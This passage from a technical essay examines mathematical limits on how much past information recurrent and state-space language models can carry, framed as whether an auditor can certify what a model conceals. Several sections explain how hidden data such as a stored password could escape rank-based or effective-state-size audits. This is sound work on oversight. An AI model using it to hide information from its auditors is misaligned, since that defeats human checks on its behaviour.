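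In the similarity task, the network reads a sequence and decides at the end whether its two halves match completely, in half of their positions or not at all. Three-layer networks could solve it for sequences of 120 characters, while a one-layer network reached only 40. Ziv repeated the experiments with another kind of orthogonal network and drew fresh examples at every training step, so that the results would depend on what the networks could represent and not on how well they generalised. In Ziv's version of the similarity task, each half is blank except for a 30-character string, which is in the same position in both halves. Three-layer networks solved this version at a length of 1,350, and one-layer networks at 270. Ziv also removed the delay from the copying task and lengthened the string to as many as 1,000 bits, and the deeper networks again stored more for their size. The gain was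 much smaller on real data. When the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time in scrambled order, a three-layer network with 167,000 parameters classified 97.2% correctly, and a one-layer network with 187,000 parameters classified 96.8% correctly.

These results agree with the theorem, but a shallow network that failed might have succeeded with better training. They are better evidence of how far ordinary networks are from the bond-dimension limit. A matrix product state would need a bond dimension of 2¹⁵⁰ to generate the copying sequences, one dimension for each possible string, but the networks that solved the task needed at most 65,536 multiply-and-add operations.

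### How one number can carry the whole past

A nonlinear update does more damage to the limit than depth does. Take the earlier memory that stores every bit as a digit of one binary fraction u, but reveals at most one bit through a linear readout. Now let the network do the following once it reads a marker:

1. Output 1 if u is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise.
2. Replace u by 2u minus the bit it has just output.

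The first digit of u is the most recent bit, and doubling moves the next digit into first place, so the network outputs every bit it has read, starting with the most recent. After 64 random bits, past and future share 64 bits of information, although the state still consists of the constant 1 and a single number. The comparison with 1/2 is the only nonlinear operation. Only the precision of u now limits how many bits the state can hold, and a 16-bit number could hold at most 16 of the 64.

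The comparison is an abrupt step, but smooth curves also destroy the rank limit. Suppose the output is the logistic function of u + v, where u summarises the past and v the future:

f(u, v) = 1/(1 + e^(−u−v))

If u and v each take 1,024 different values, the past-future matrix has full rank, 1,024. This is because it is a rescaled Cauchy matrix, with entries of the form 1/(a + b), which is invertible whenever all the a's differ and all the b's differ. But for u and v between 0 and 1 the curve is almost a straight line, and a straight line in u + v gives a matrix of rank 2, so the first two singular values hold nearly all of the weight.

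For nonlinear networks, the rank may be at its maximum even when the past hardly matters. Entropy accounts for the weights, so a bound on entropy may still be possible.

### Paul's bound on entropy

Paul (2025), in *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states*, proves a bound of this kind. A neural quantum state is a neural network that physicists use to describe a system of n spins, each of which is +1 or −1. The network takes a configuration of the spins as input and returns its amplitude. Paul considers networks without loops that contain k scalar nonlinearities, meaning k places where the network applies a curve to a single number. For any division of the spins into two groups, the entanglement entropy satisfies

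S ≤ c k log n

for some constant c, provided that the curves are smooth enough. Since these are amplitudes, the entropy in turn limits the mutual information between the groups. The proof has three steps.

The first step reduces the n input spins to a few collective variables. If we order the nonlinearities so that each comes after those that feed into it, the first acts on a single weighted sum of the spins. Each later one acts on another weighted sum plus results the network has already computed, so it introduces at most one new variable. The output layer may introduce one more. The amplitude is therefore a function G(t₁, …, t_μ) of at most μ = k + 1 weighted sums, however many spins there are.

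Next, Paul replaces G by a polynomial. Paul assumes that G is analytic and bounded in a region of the complex plane around the values the variables can take, and that neither the region nor the bound depends on n. The weighted sums must also stay within a fixed range as n grows. Under these conditions, a polynomial of degree d in each variable approximates G with an error that shrinks exponentially in d. The error has to be smaller than a typical amplitude, which is about 2^(−n/2) because a system of n spins has 2ⁿ amplitudes whose squares add up to 1. A degree proportional to n is enough to achieve this.

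The last step is to count ranks, much as for the two-layer circuit. Each variable splits into a part from one group of spins and a part from the other, tᵢ = xᵢ + yᵢ. Multiplying out the powers of xᵢ + yᵢ turns the polynomial into a sum of at most ((d + 1)(d + 2)/2)^μ products. The entropy of the approximate state is at most the logarithm of this number, which is of order μ log d, or μ log n. A standard inequality in quantum information theory shows that the entropy of the true state differs from that of the approximate state by at most a constant.

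According to Paul, the assumption about G is meant to prevent a network from "hiding" a large amount of complexity in a few nonlinearities. The network that outputs the digits of a stored number hides complexity in this way.

### One nonlinearity, and entropy that still grows

Paul uses an example called the Dicke state to show that no better proof could remove the log n. This state gives the same amplitude to every configuration with equally many +1s and −1s, and zero to all others. Computing it takes only one nonlinearity, a function that is 1 at zero and 0 at every other whole number, applied to the sum of the spins.

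If the row of spins is cut in half, the second half depends on the first only through the number of +1s in the first. In a random balanced configuration this number varies by order √n around its average, so there are about √n likely values, and the entropy is ½ log n plus a constant. The entropy is 3.4 bits for 100 spins and 6.7 bits for 10,000. The function in this example is too sharp for Paul's assumption, but it equals a polynomial of degree n on the values that the sum can take, so the counting argument applies directly.

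Even one nonlinearity allows the shared information to grow, although very slowly, without limit as the sequence gets longer, so fixing the number of nonlinearities does not bound it.

Paul also computed the entropy of networks with random weights, for up to 22 spins and with 20 networks for each setting. In three designs with few nonlinearities (a single nonlinearity, a small multilayer network and a small transformer), the entropy growth was consistent with a logarithm. The fourth design was a sum of k cosines of random weighted sums. Its entropy grew slowly when k was much smaller than n, and roughly in proportion to the number of spins when k was much larger. These tests support the proof but add little evidence about cases the proof doesn't cover. With 22 spins it is hard to tell a logarithm from other slow curves, and random weights give no information about the worst case, which is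 what matters for detecting concealment.

### Why this does not certify a recurrent model

A recurrent network has a loop, so Paul's theorem does not apply to it directly. One can unroll it over T steps, which means writing out every step as a separate part of one long network. If each step uses k_cell nonlinearities, the unrolled network has about T · k_cell of them, and the bound becomes

S = O(T · k_cell · log n)

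But half of a sequence of n two-valued inputs can hold at most n/2 bits. With one input per step, n equals T, so the bound is above this limit even if each step has only one nonlinearity. If n = 1,000 and polynomials of degree 1,000 are accurate enough, each collective variable adds 18.9 bits to the bound. The bound then reaches the limit of 500 bits at 27 variables, or 26 nonlinearities. A recurrent network with one nonlinearity per step would have 1,000 nonlinearities.

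The same happens to any network that processes each token separately, including transformers. Paul kept k small in the test transformer by dividing the spins into a few large patches.

The past can affect the future only through the R numbers in the state, so one could avoid counting every nonlinearity by approximating everything that happens after the cut with a polynomial of degree d in those numbers. The rank would then be at most (d + 1)^R and the entropy around R log₂ d, neither of which depends on k. For 4,096 units and d = 1,000, the entropy limit is about 41,000 bits, which is not a great improvement on the 65,536 state bits of such a network at 16 bits per unit. The degree may also have to be far higher. The network that recites its digits doubles any difference in u at every step, so a polynomial would need a degree of about 2ⁿ to approximate it for n steps. The logarithm of that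 degree is n, so the limit is again as large as everything the network could have read.

Paul's assumption also excludes ReLU, the function max(0, x), which has a corner at zero. Near a corner, the error of the best degree-d polynomial falls only in proportion to 1/d. Getting the error below 2^(−n/2) would require a degree of about 2^(n/2), whose logarithm is n/2. Smoothing the corner does not help, because a smooth curve that follows ReLU closely enough bends so sharply that the region where it is analytic and bounded shrinks with n. Paul suspects that the theorem can be extended, since random ReLU networks in the tests had entropy that grew just as slowly, or almost none. Until someone proves this, the theorem provides no certificate for a ReLU network. It also does not cover the orthogonal networks that Levine and colleagues trained, because they use a variant of ReLU.

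Even for a network that meets all the conditions, an auditor would need a value for c, which depends on how far into the complex plane G remains well behaved. Paul gives one explicit formula, for multilayer networks whose curves are polynomials of degree h. With width w and depth ℓ, the entropy is at most

w log₂[(h^ℓ + 1)(h^ℓ + 2)/2]

or about 2wℓ log₂ h when h^ℓ is large. For ten units per layer, three layers and quadratic curves, this is 55 bits, whatever the number of inputs. It is a genuine certificate for a small network of fixed depth. An unrolled recurrent network gets deeper with every step.

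### A count that survives if the readout is linear

A theorem from reservoir computing limits the information-processing capacity of a nonlinear system, and the limit depends only on the size of the system's state. In reservoir computing, engineers feed a signal into a fixed dynamical system, called the reservoir, and train only a linear readout of its state.

A system's capacity for a function z of its input history, such as the input three steps ago or the product of the last two, measures how well the best linear readout can reproduce z when the inputs are independent and random. The capacity is 1 if the readout reproduces z perfectly, 0 if it does no better than a constant zero, and otherwise 1 minus the relative squared error. *Gaussian states of continuous-variable quantum systems provide universal and versatile reservoir computing* (2020) states the theorem that the capacities for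 any set of mutually orthogonal functions (uncorrelated ones, if their means are zero) add up to at most the number of linearly independent observables that the readout uses. The total equals that number if the system has fading memory, meaning that the effect of old inputs dies away.

Each state variable is a function of the input history, so N of them span a space of at most N dimensions. The capacity for z is the squared length of the projection of z, scaled to length 1, onto that space. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors, the squared lengths of their projections onto an N-dimensional space add up to at most N. This argument doesn't depend on how the system updates its state, so a network of 50 units with any nonlinearity has a total capacity of at most 50.

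If the bits are −1 and +1, a linear readout of the single number u has a capacity of 3/4 for the latest bit, 3/16 for the one before it, 3/64 for the next, and so on. The capacities add up to 1, as the theorem requires for one state variable. A readout that can extract digits recovers the last ten bits perfectly and can also compute every product of them. Together, the bits and their products are 1,023 mutually orthogonal functions computed from one number.

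A nonlinear readout thus in effect adds state variables. If it can combine the squares and pairwise products of the 50 original values as well as the values themselves, the ceiling rises from 50 to 1,325, the total number of quantities available. If the readout is unrestricted, the theorem sets no limit that depends on N. *The ebbs and flows of quantum learning and sensing* (2026), which applies the measure to quantum reservoirs, accordingly describes the total as the number of orthogonal functions that are "linearly accessible" from the measured features.

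The theorem therefore helps describe what an auditor can find with linear probes, but not what a language model can conceal. The model's later layers process the state through gates, multiplications and a softmax, so they can use information that no linear probe would pick up. Capacity is also averaged over random inputs and is not measured in bits.

A stricter limit applies when the update and the readout are both linear. *A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing* (2026) shows that such a system's capacity at any fixed delay cannot exceed the capacity already present in the encoded input. The linear update can store and mix encoded inputs, but every nonlinear function of a single input has to come from the encoder. If the encoder passes on only the value of each input, for example, no linear readout can recover the square of an input from five steps ago, however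 many state variables there are.

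## A single state-space or linear-attention layer

State-space and linear-attention layers update their state linearly, and most of the nonlinear computation happens in other parts of the model. For one such layer, the size of the state is again an exact limit on how many numbers can pass from the layer's earlier inputs to its later outputs, but a single number may contain many bits.

### The layer as a matrix

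Take a layer that reads one number xₜ at each step, outputs one number yₜ, and has a state hₜ of N numbers:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ,  yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

Aₜ is an N × N matrix, and Bₜ and Cₜ are vectors of length N. If the state starts at zero, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, so the whole layer amounts to one matrix multiplication, y = Tx. The weight of input i in output j is

Tⱼᵢ = Cⱼᵀ Aⱼ Aⱼ₋₁ ⋯ Aᵢ₊₁ Bᵢ  for i ≤ j

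and zero for i > j, because no output depends on later inputs. Bᵢ writes the input into the state, the A matrices carry it forward, and Cⱼ reads it out.

Now cut the sequence after step t, and take the block of T whose columns are the inputs up to t and whose rows are the outputs after t. Each entry of the block splits at the cut:

Tⱼᵢ = [Cⱼᵀ Aⱼ ⋯ Aₜ₊₁] · [Aₜ ⋯ Aᵢ₊₁ Bᵢ]

The left bracket is a row of N numbers that does not depend on i, and the right bracket is a column of N numbers that does not depend on j. The block is therefore the product of a matrix with N columns and a matrix with N rows, so its rank, the operator rank, is at most N. Multiplying the second matrix by the past inputs gives the state hₜ.

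The argument that bounded the rank of a matrix product state also applies here, but to a far smaller matrix. This matrix has a column for each past position and a row for each future position, whereas the earlier ones had a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future. For a text of 1,000 tokens cut in the middle, it is 500 × 500, so a computer can find its singular values directly.

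A lower-triangular matrix is N-semiseparable if every block on or below its diagonal has rank at most N. Mathematicians had long studied such matrices when *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), the paper that introduced Mamba-2, showed that state-space layers with N state numbers compute exactly the transformations these matrices describe. Storing an N-semiseparable matrix for T steps takes about NT numbers instead of T². Dao and Gu sought speed, and the algorithm they built on this saving ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's while allowing states at least eight times as large.

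### A layer with two state numbers

Suppose the first state number is a running total of the inputs, and the second is a total that halves at each step before the new input is added. The output is the sum of the two. For six steps and a cut after the third, the block is:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₄ | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| y₅ | 1.0625 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| y₆ | 1.03125 | 1.0625 | 1.125 |

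The difference between the first and second rows is twice the difference between the second and third, so the rank is 2, not 3. The state at the cut is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃, x₁/4 + x₂/2 + x₃). Adding 2, −3 and 1 to x₁, x₂ and x₃ respectively changes neither number, so it cannot affect any later output.

The rank of the whole matrix T would not show this. T is triangular with 2s on the diagonal, so its rank is 6, even though only two numbers cross the cut.

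In linear attention, each row of the state matrix is a separate recurrence of the kind above, and all the rows share the same T. If keys and values each have 128 numbers, the block for one row has rank at most 128, and the blocks for all 128 rows together have rank at most 16,384, which is the number of entries in the state. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) likewise counts one scalar memory per entry. Gated DeltaNet has the same form, with Aₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ).

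The rank of the state matrix itself is a different quantity. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) divides an effective rank of the state by the largest possible rank to measure how evenly a layer fills its memory. A 128 × 128 state of rank 1 has less than 1% of the largest possible rank, but it still takes 255 numbers to specify.

### Effective state size

A trained layer may use less of its state than its design allows. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the layer uses by its effective state size, which is the rank of the matrix block that maps past inputs to future outputs.

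If the matrices A, B and C do not depend on the input, this rank is exactly the smallest state size with which any linear recurrence can reproduce the layer. The proof constructs such a recurrence by factoring the block at each cut into two matrices whose shared dimension equals the rank. The right-hand factor defines a new, smaller state as a function of the past inputs. Its last column gives the new B, the top row of the left-hand factor gives the new C, and comparing the right-hand factors at neighbouring cuts gives the new A. The smallest weighted automaton for a function can be constructed from the function's Hankel matrix in much the same way.

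An auditor could find T for such a layer by feeding in a single 1 at each position in turn and recording the outputs. Because the layer is linear, the resulting count is a certificate that holds for every input of that length.

In practice, rounding errors make almost every computed singular value slightly different from zero, so Parnichkun and colleagues use two approximate counts. The first chooses a tolerance τ and counts the singular values above it:

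tolerance version = number of σₘ greater than τ

Dropping the other singular values changes the block by at most τ, in the sense that past inputs of total length 1 never change the future outputs by more than τ through the dropped part. The second count needs no threshold:

entropy version = exp(−Σ pₘ ln pₘ),  pₘ = σₘ / Σ σ

The entropy version of effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, normalised to sum to 1. Entanglement entropy squares the singular values before normalising them. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy version gives k. The block in the example has singular values of about 3.53 and 0.12, so the tolerance version gives 2 at τ = 0.01 and 1 at τ = 0.2, and the entropy version gives 1.16.

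### When the matrix depends on the input

In Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and most other current recurrent layers, the coefficients depend on the input, so each text has its own T. The design still limits the rank to N for every text, but the measured rank is now only a lower bound on the state size that any equivalent recurrence needs, according to *How Effectively Does a Model Use Its Memory*, a short account by Liquid AI, which took part in the research.

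The bound can fall short because the block includes the queries from the rest of that particular text. Suppose a linear-attention layer has stored the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1). If both remaining queries are (1, 0), the block is

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 1 | 0 |
| Second query | 1 | 0 |

and its rank is 1. The 7 is still in the state, and a text that went on with the query (0, 1) would retrieve it. A recurrence with only one state number would have to know in advance which value the rest of the text asks for.

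This is a serious weakness if the concern is concealed context. A stored password that no query in the test text retrieves adds nothing to the effective state size. Parnichkun and colleagues also describe a causal version, the rank of the right-hand factor alone, which depends only on the past. In this example it is 2 for any queries. But it describes only one text at a time, and a layer might store more from a different text.

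Information can also cross the cut without passing through the state. Mamba layers normally contain a short convolution, which mixes the last few inputs before the layer computes its coefficients. Inputs from just before the cut can therefore affect the queries just after it through the convolution, so a full count has to include the convolution's small memory.

### Tests on associative recall

Parnichkun and colleagues tested whether effective state size predicts how well models remember. They used a task called multi-query associative recall, in which a model reads a list of key–value pairs and then has to give the right value for each key it is asked about. The lists had 8 to 128 pairs, the sequences had 64 to 2,048 tokens, and the vocabulary had 8,192 symbols. Each model had two layers of one type, along with two feed-forward layers that process each position separately. The four types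 differ mainly in how they forget:

- Linear attention never decays its state.
- Weighted linear attention has decay rates that it learns in training and then keeps fixed.
- Gated linear attention computes its decay rates from the input.
- Softmax attention keeps every past key and value in a cache.

The three recurrent types had between 8 and 128 state numbers per channel, where a channel is one entry of the value vector.

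Across the sweep, accuracy correlated much more strongly with effective state size per key–value pair than with available state size per pair. Without dividing by the number of pairs, the correlation largely disappeared, because harder tasks need more memory.

Models failed in two ways. Those with only 8 state numbers per channel used nearly all of them, and their accuracy fell as the lists grew. With 128 pairs, gated and weighted linear attention left much of their state unused, even when it was large. Their decay factors multiply from step to step, so early inputs shrink towards zero. Plain linear attention, which has no decay, avoided this. On sequences of 4,096 tokens with 128 pairs, the gated and weighted layers did worse than plain linear attention, but did better than it when a training penalty pushed their decay factors towards 1.

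A larger state did not always improve accuracy. For the original Mamba layer without its short convolution, accuracy stayed at about zero with state sizes from 16 to 256. The layer's effective state size before training did not rise consistently with the number of state entries. The researchers traced this to how the layer sets its decay rates, which makes each added entry decay faster than the one before.

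These results make effective state size a good indicator of how much memory a layer uses on a typical input, but not a measure of how much the layer remembers. In one softmax-attention model, effective state size kept falling during training after the model had solved the task, so the same recall was possible with a smaller effective state size.

### What separators do to the state

The researchers also applied the measure to trained language models. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B, a state-space model, short sentences about mangoes, giraffes, typewriters and Jupiter, separated by a special token that marks the end of a passage. The effective state size dipped at each of these tokens, as expected if the model were clearing its memory for a new subject. The dips were much smaller when full stops replaced the tokens.

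To compare the four layer types, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model of each under identical conditions and measured the models at several tolerances.

| Layer type | Lowest tolerance at which separators change the effective state size |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 0.01 |
| Gated linear attention | 0.1 |
| Weighted linear attention | 1.0, and only slightly |
| Linear attention | No visible change |

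The models ranked in the same order on a test of recall in ordinary text, which measured how well they predicted the second token of a pair that had already occurred. The first three were about equally good at prediction overall. Parnichkun and colleagues conclude that language models need to have enough state and to adjust how much of it they use.

The tolerances matter more to an auditor than the ranking. In the gated model, the dips appeared only at a tolerance of 0.1 or more. At lower tolerances, which also count weaker directions, separators made no visible difference. This suggests that the gates shrink the earlier passage's influence without erasing it, so the dip does not prove that the model has forgotten the passage.

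### Numbers and bits

Suppose a layer's state has 1,024 numbers. How many bits of the past can reach the generated text depends on how the text's probabilities are computed from the state. If the probability of every possible future is linear in the state, the log-rank bound proved for the one-layer multiplicative network applies, and past and future share at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If later layers read the state nonlinearly, the only general limit is the size of the state, which is 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number. The operator rank is at most 1,024 in both cases, because it counts the numbers that cross the cut, not the bits in each number.

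A hidden Markov model with 1,024 hidden states is an example of the linear case. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) shows that the distant past adds little to predictions of such a model's output. If past and future share I bits of information, a predictor that sees only the last I/ε symbols is on average within ε bits per symbol of the best possible prediction. With 1,024 states, past and future share at most 10 bits, so a window of 100 symbols is enough for an average error of 0.1 bits per symbol.

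They also warn that the result does not hold in reverse. For some sequences, the memory needed to keep everything relevant to the future is exponentially larger than the mutual information, so an auditor who measured 10 bits of mutual information could not conclude that the model stores only 10 bits.

A softmax at the output is enough to make a language model nonlinear. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* proves that a model's past-future matrices of logits have rank at most d if and only if the model is equivalent to a recurrence with a d-dimensional state. In this recurrence, each new token selects the matrix that updates the state, and the logits are a linear readout of the state. A language model made of one state-space layer and a softmax, with no other nonlinearity, can be written in this form, so its state limits the rank of its logit matrices exactly.

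The earlier memory that recites stored digits also fits, with state (1, u). Recording a bit updates the state linearly. Reciting does too, if the digit z that the model has just written selects the update from u to 2u − z. The score for writing a 1 instead of a 0 is also linear in the state, K(2u − 1), and if K is large enough, the softmax almost always picks the right digit. The logits have rank 2, however many bits the model recites. Real state-space layers usually have decay factors of at most 1, so they cannot double u. The model could instead subtract each digit at its place value and increase K at every step to read out the remainder.

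Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much trained language models can read out of a single input vector. They kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. Llama-3.2-1B, whose input vectors have 2,048 numbers, could reproduce up to 512 tokens of a book. With random words, which the model cannot guess from its knowledge of English, the vector supplied about 2,265 bits. A linear readout of 2,048 numbers would allow 11 bits, and the full capacity at 16 bits per number is 32,768 bits.

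The nonlinear ceiling was thus about 14 times too high here, while the linear one would have been about 200 times too low. Each vector was optimised separately for its text, so the experiment shows what a model can read from a vector, not what it would store on its own. But Mamba-1.4B, a purely recurrent model, also reproduced 512 tokens from one vector. It has no cache, so its state had to carry any information about later tokens that it could not infer from the text already written.

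### Why a small singular value certifies little

A layer with two past inputs and two future outputs, y₃ = x₁ and y₄ = 0.001 x₂, carries two numbers, but its effective state size is close to 1. The singular values of its block are 1 and 0.001, so the entropy version is about 1.008 and the tolerance version at τ = 0.01 is 1. A later layer can still multiply y₄ by 1,000 and recover x₂ in full, even if x₂ is a 16-bit number that encodes part of a password.

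Floating-point arithmetic does little to prevent this. It stores a number's scale separately from its digits, so a number made a thousand times smaller normally loses almost no precision. Many models also normalise the output of each layer, which brings a uniformly small output back to a typical size without any special training.

The entropy version doesn't change when all the singular values are scaled by the same factor. Two singular values of 0.001 give exactly 2, the same as two singular values of 1. The entropy version can therefore give a high value to a layer whose singular values are all close to zero, so Parnichkun and colleagues switched to the tolerance version when they studied layers that had stopped using their state.

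They also trained smaller layers, with 16 to 128 state numbers, to imitate gated layers with 256, and the imitation was better when the original layer had a low effective state size. This is good evidence that the unused directions matter little on average, but a direction the model rarely uses would barely affect an average. Low-rank states can matter even on standard tests. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the parts of a layer with low-rank states did far more damage than removing those with high-rank states.

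A small singular value limits information only if there is noise that later layers cannot remove. Suppose x₂ has variance 1 and the layer adds random noise with standard deviation s to y₄. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, y₄ carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 0.001²/s²) bits about x₂. That is about 0.007 bits for s = 0.01 and about 10 bits for s = 0.000001. Rounding has a similar effect when a large and a small signal share one number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 1 are 0.004 to 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to 1 changes nothing. A network can avoid this loss by storing the small signal in a separate number, as the layer above does with y₄.

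## The state of a whole language model, counted in bits

A language model stacks dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, so neither bond dimension nor operator rank limits how much information its past and future can share. In a purely recurrent model, the number of bits in the state still limits this information, because that limit requires only that the state have finitely many possible values.

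### Proof of the limit

Let X be the text before a given point, Z the state of all the model's layers at that point, and Y the text the model writes after it. The model produces Y from Z and the random draws it uses to pick tokens, and those draws do not depend on X. The model also takes each new token as input, but that token comes from Z and the draws too. Given Z, X therefore provides no further information about Y, that is, I(X; Y | Z) = 0.

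There are two ways to add up the information that X and Z together give about Y:

I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y) + I(Z; Y | X)

The last term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right is never negative. Hence I(X; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y), a result known as the data-processing inequality. Z cannot share more information with anything than its own entropy H(Z), and the entropy of a variable with n possible values is at most log₂ n. A state of N numbers, each stored in b bits, has 2^(Nb) possible values, so

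I(X; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Z) ≤ N · b

The right-hand side is the number of state bits, B. The bound holds for any weights, any number of layers and any distribution of past texts, so it is a certificate. *L²M* (Chen, Comas and colleagues, 2025) proves it in the form C · N + log M, where C is a constant and M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The log M term accounts for the last token of the past, which is counted separately because the proof uses the state from just before the model reads it.

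An auditor still has to make sure that information from the past can reach the future only through the state. A chat service that feeds in the whole conversation again at every turn bypasses the state, because the model can reread the earlier text. In a hybrid model, the growing cache is part of Z, so the limit grows with it.

### The rank of a finite-state model

Finite precision limits the separation rank too. Let f(a, b) be any function that the model computes from a past a and a future b by way of its state, and let gₛ(b) be the value of the function when the model is in state s at the cut. Then

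f(a, b) = Σₛ [a leads to s] · gₛ(b)

where the bracket is 1 if the past a leaves the model in state s, and 0 otherwise. (If f is the joint probability of past and future, the bracket also contains the probability of a.) Each term is a function of the past times a function of the future, and there is one term for each state. The separation rank is therefore at most 2^B, and its logarithm is at most B. Entanglement entropy cannot exceed that logarithm, so it is at most B as well.

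The logarithm of the rank is therefore never a looser limit than the number of state bits. The two limits are equal for the network that outputs the digits of one stored number u. If u has 16 bits, the network has 65,536 possible states and outputs a different string from each, so the rank is 65,536 and both limits are 16 bits. For the two-unit network that tracks whether a count is even or odd, the rank is 2, which gives a limit of one bit, while the state holds two 16-bit numbers, which gives a limit of 32 bits.

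Nobody can calculate the rank for a whole language model, because the matrix has a row for every possible past and the nonlinear steps between layers rule out the shortcuts that work for simpler networks. The remaining measure is B, which also describes the model as it actually runs. Rounding is nonlinear, so on a real computer the rank limit of a linear network holds only up to rounding errors, whereas a count of states covers the rounded network exactly.

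### Why the limit needs rounding or noise

With exact real numbers, the argument would give no limit, because a single number, such as the u of the digit-reciting network, could store a past of any length. Rounding prevents this, and so does noise, which limits how much information a number can carry however precisely the computer stores it. Some smoothness conditions can also give a limit. An appendix to *L²M* allows exact real numbers but assumes that all states lie within a fixed distance of the origin and that nearby states lead to futures of nearly equal entropy. It then rounds each state to the nearest of finitely many points. The logarithm of the number of points is proportional to N, which gives a limit of the same form as before.

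This assumption is too weak. In the network that recites digits, every state leads to one certain future, so all the entropies are zero and therefore equal. Yet with exact arithmetic, its past and future can share any number of bits. The proof would work if nearby states had to give nearly the same probability to every future. This gap in the proof doesn't matter for a model on a digital computer, because rounding makes the number of states finite anyway.

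### The count for Mamba-2 2.7B

Mamba-2 2.7B is a purely recurrent language model with 2.7 billion parameters. It has 64 layers, each layer has 5,120 channels, and each channel has 128 state numbers:

64 × 5,120 × 128 = 41,943,040 numbers

At 16 bits per number, the state takes up 671 million bits, or 84 megabytes. The short convolutions, which keep the last three inputs of each layer, add about 2.5%. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers would double the total without changing what the model has learned.

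The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a randomly chosen token takes 15.6 bits. The state could therefore in principle hold some 43 million arbitrary tokens, the length of several hundred novels, or nearly 18 million random eight-letter passwords. The certificate rules out the possibility that the model has memorised a random 100-megabyte file from its input, but it rules out hardly anything an auditor would worry about.

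### How much the two halves of a text share

We can judge how loose this ceiling is by comparing it with the amount of information that ordinary text requires a model to carry. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between two whole blocks of text, which Chen and colleagues call bipartite mutual information. Many earlier studies instead measured two-point mutual information, the information that one token gives about another a fixed distance away.

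Two-point information can be badly misleading about how much a model must remember. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text that repeats a single token, picked at random from M possibilities. Any two tokens share log M bits, however far apart they are, so the two-point measure suggests very strong long-range dependence. But any two blocks also share only log M bits, whatever their length, and a model needs to remember just one token.

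The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a later bit is 1 exactly when two earlier random bits differ. Neither earlier bit alone gives any information about the later one, so every two-point value is zero, yet the two together determine it. An auditor who checked for dependence one pair of tokens at a time would miss a secret split this way.

Chen and colleagues also built two families of artificial sequences from normally distributed random numbers. Both start from four correlated numbers, and each added layer makes the sequence four times as long by mixing existing numbers with fresh random ones. Three out of every four numbers entering the mix come from copies of the layer below in the first family, compared with one out of four in the second. The two-point information at the greatest separation falls with length in the same way in both families, but the bipartite information grows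 as a power of the length in the first and only as its logarithm in the second.

For real text, the researchers used Wikipedia and PG19, a collection of books published before 1919. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so they used Llama 3.1 405B, a large transformer from Meta, to approximate them. They calculated how well the model predicts the second part of a text with and without the first part. The difference estimates the mutual information between the two parts, and this estimate grew as a power of the text's length, L^β. A second estimator gave the same kind of curve. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts the reported exponents β at about 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the model, the corpus and the estimator.

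Chen and colleagues argue that the true exponents are probably higher. The estimate is too large at short lengths, because the stand-in model predicts badly when a text begins partway through a sentence, and too small at long lengths, because the model doesn't use all of the text it is given. Two weaker models, DeepSeek V3 Base and Llama 3.1 70B, gave lower values for long texts, but their curves were still closer to a power law than to a logarithm.

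Lufkin and colleagues have since found the same kind of growth using a finer measurement and four models from the Qwen and Llama families. They recorded how much better a model predicts a short passage when the preceding context doubles in length. The gain shrank as a power of the context length but continued at every scale they measured. They caution that the saving computed from a model is "not itself guaranteed to equal or bound" the true mutual information. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) finds that higher-order measures of entropy in text also fit an alternative to the power law, a power of the logarithm of length, which would grow far more slowly.

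If the power law is right, a recurrent model of fixed size will eventually be unable to capture all the shared information, because its state would have to grow at least as fast as L^β. Chen and colleagues call this requirement the L²M condition. With exponents of 0.57 to 0.76, the state must grow by about 50% to 70% each time the text doubles in length. A transformer's cache doubles, which is more than the condition requires, so Chen and colleagues call neither design optimal. *Mutual Information Scaling Law for Long-Context Language Modeling*, a conference abstract on the same work, compares the condition to the entanglement scaling laws that determine which tensor networks can represent a given quantum system.

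Chen and colleagues also split texts at unequal points and fitted curves with exponents between about 0.6 and 0.83. According to these fits, the two parts of a 4,096-token text share roughly 2,000 bits, which would fit into 125 of Mamba-2's 42 million state numbers. Even the steepest curve would reach the ceiling of 671 million bits only at about 15 billion tokens, far beyond the lengths the researchers measured. A real model may need much more memory than the mutual information suggests, as Sharan and colleagues warned, but the calculation gives no reason to expect the ceiling to matter for any text that people use.

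### Tests on GPT-2, Mamba and Mamba-2

Chen and colleagues tested the L²M condition by training transformers and state-space models on the first family of artificial sequences, for which they could calculate the correct predictions exactly. Each token combined 64 numbers from 64 independent sequences. The transformer, GPT-2, was about equally accurate at all lengths and positions. The smaller Mamba and Mamba-2 models became less accurate as the sequences grew longer, and at 4,096 tokens only much larger ones came close to GPT-2.

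They then trained GPT-2 and Mamba models on the PG19 books, again 4,096 tokens at a time. The table gives the average prediction loss per token, where lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 2.977 |
| Mamba | 130 million | 3.111 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.771 |
| Mamba | 370 million | 2.875 |
| Mamba | 790 million | 2.766 |

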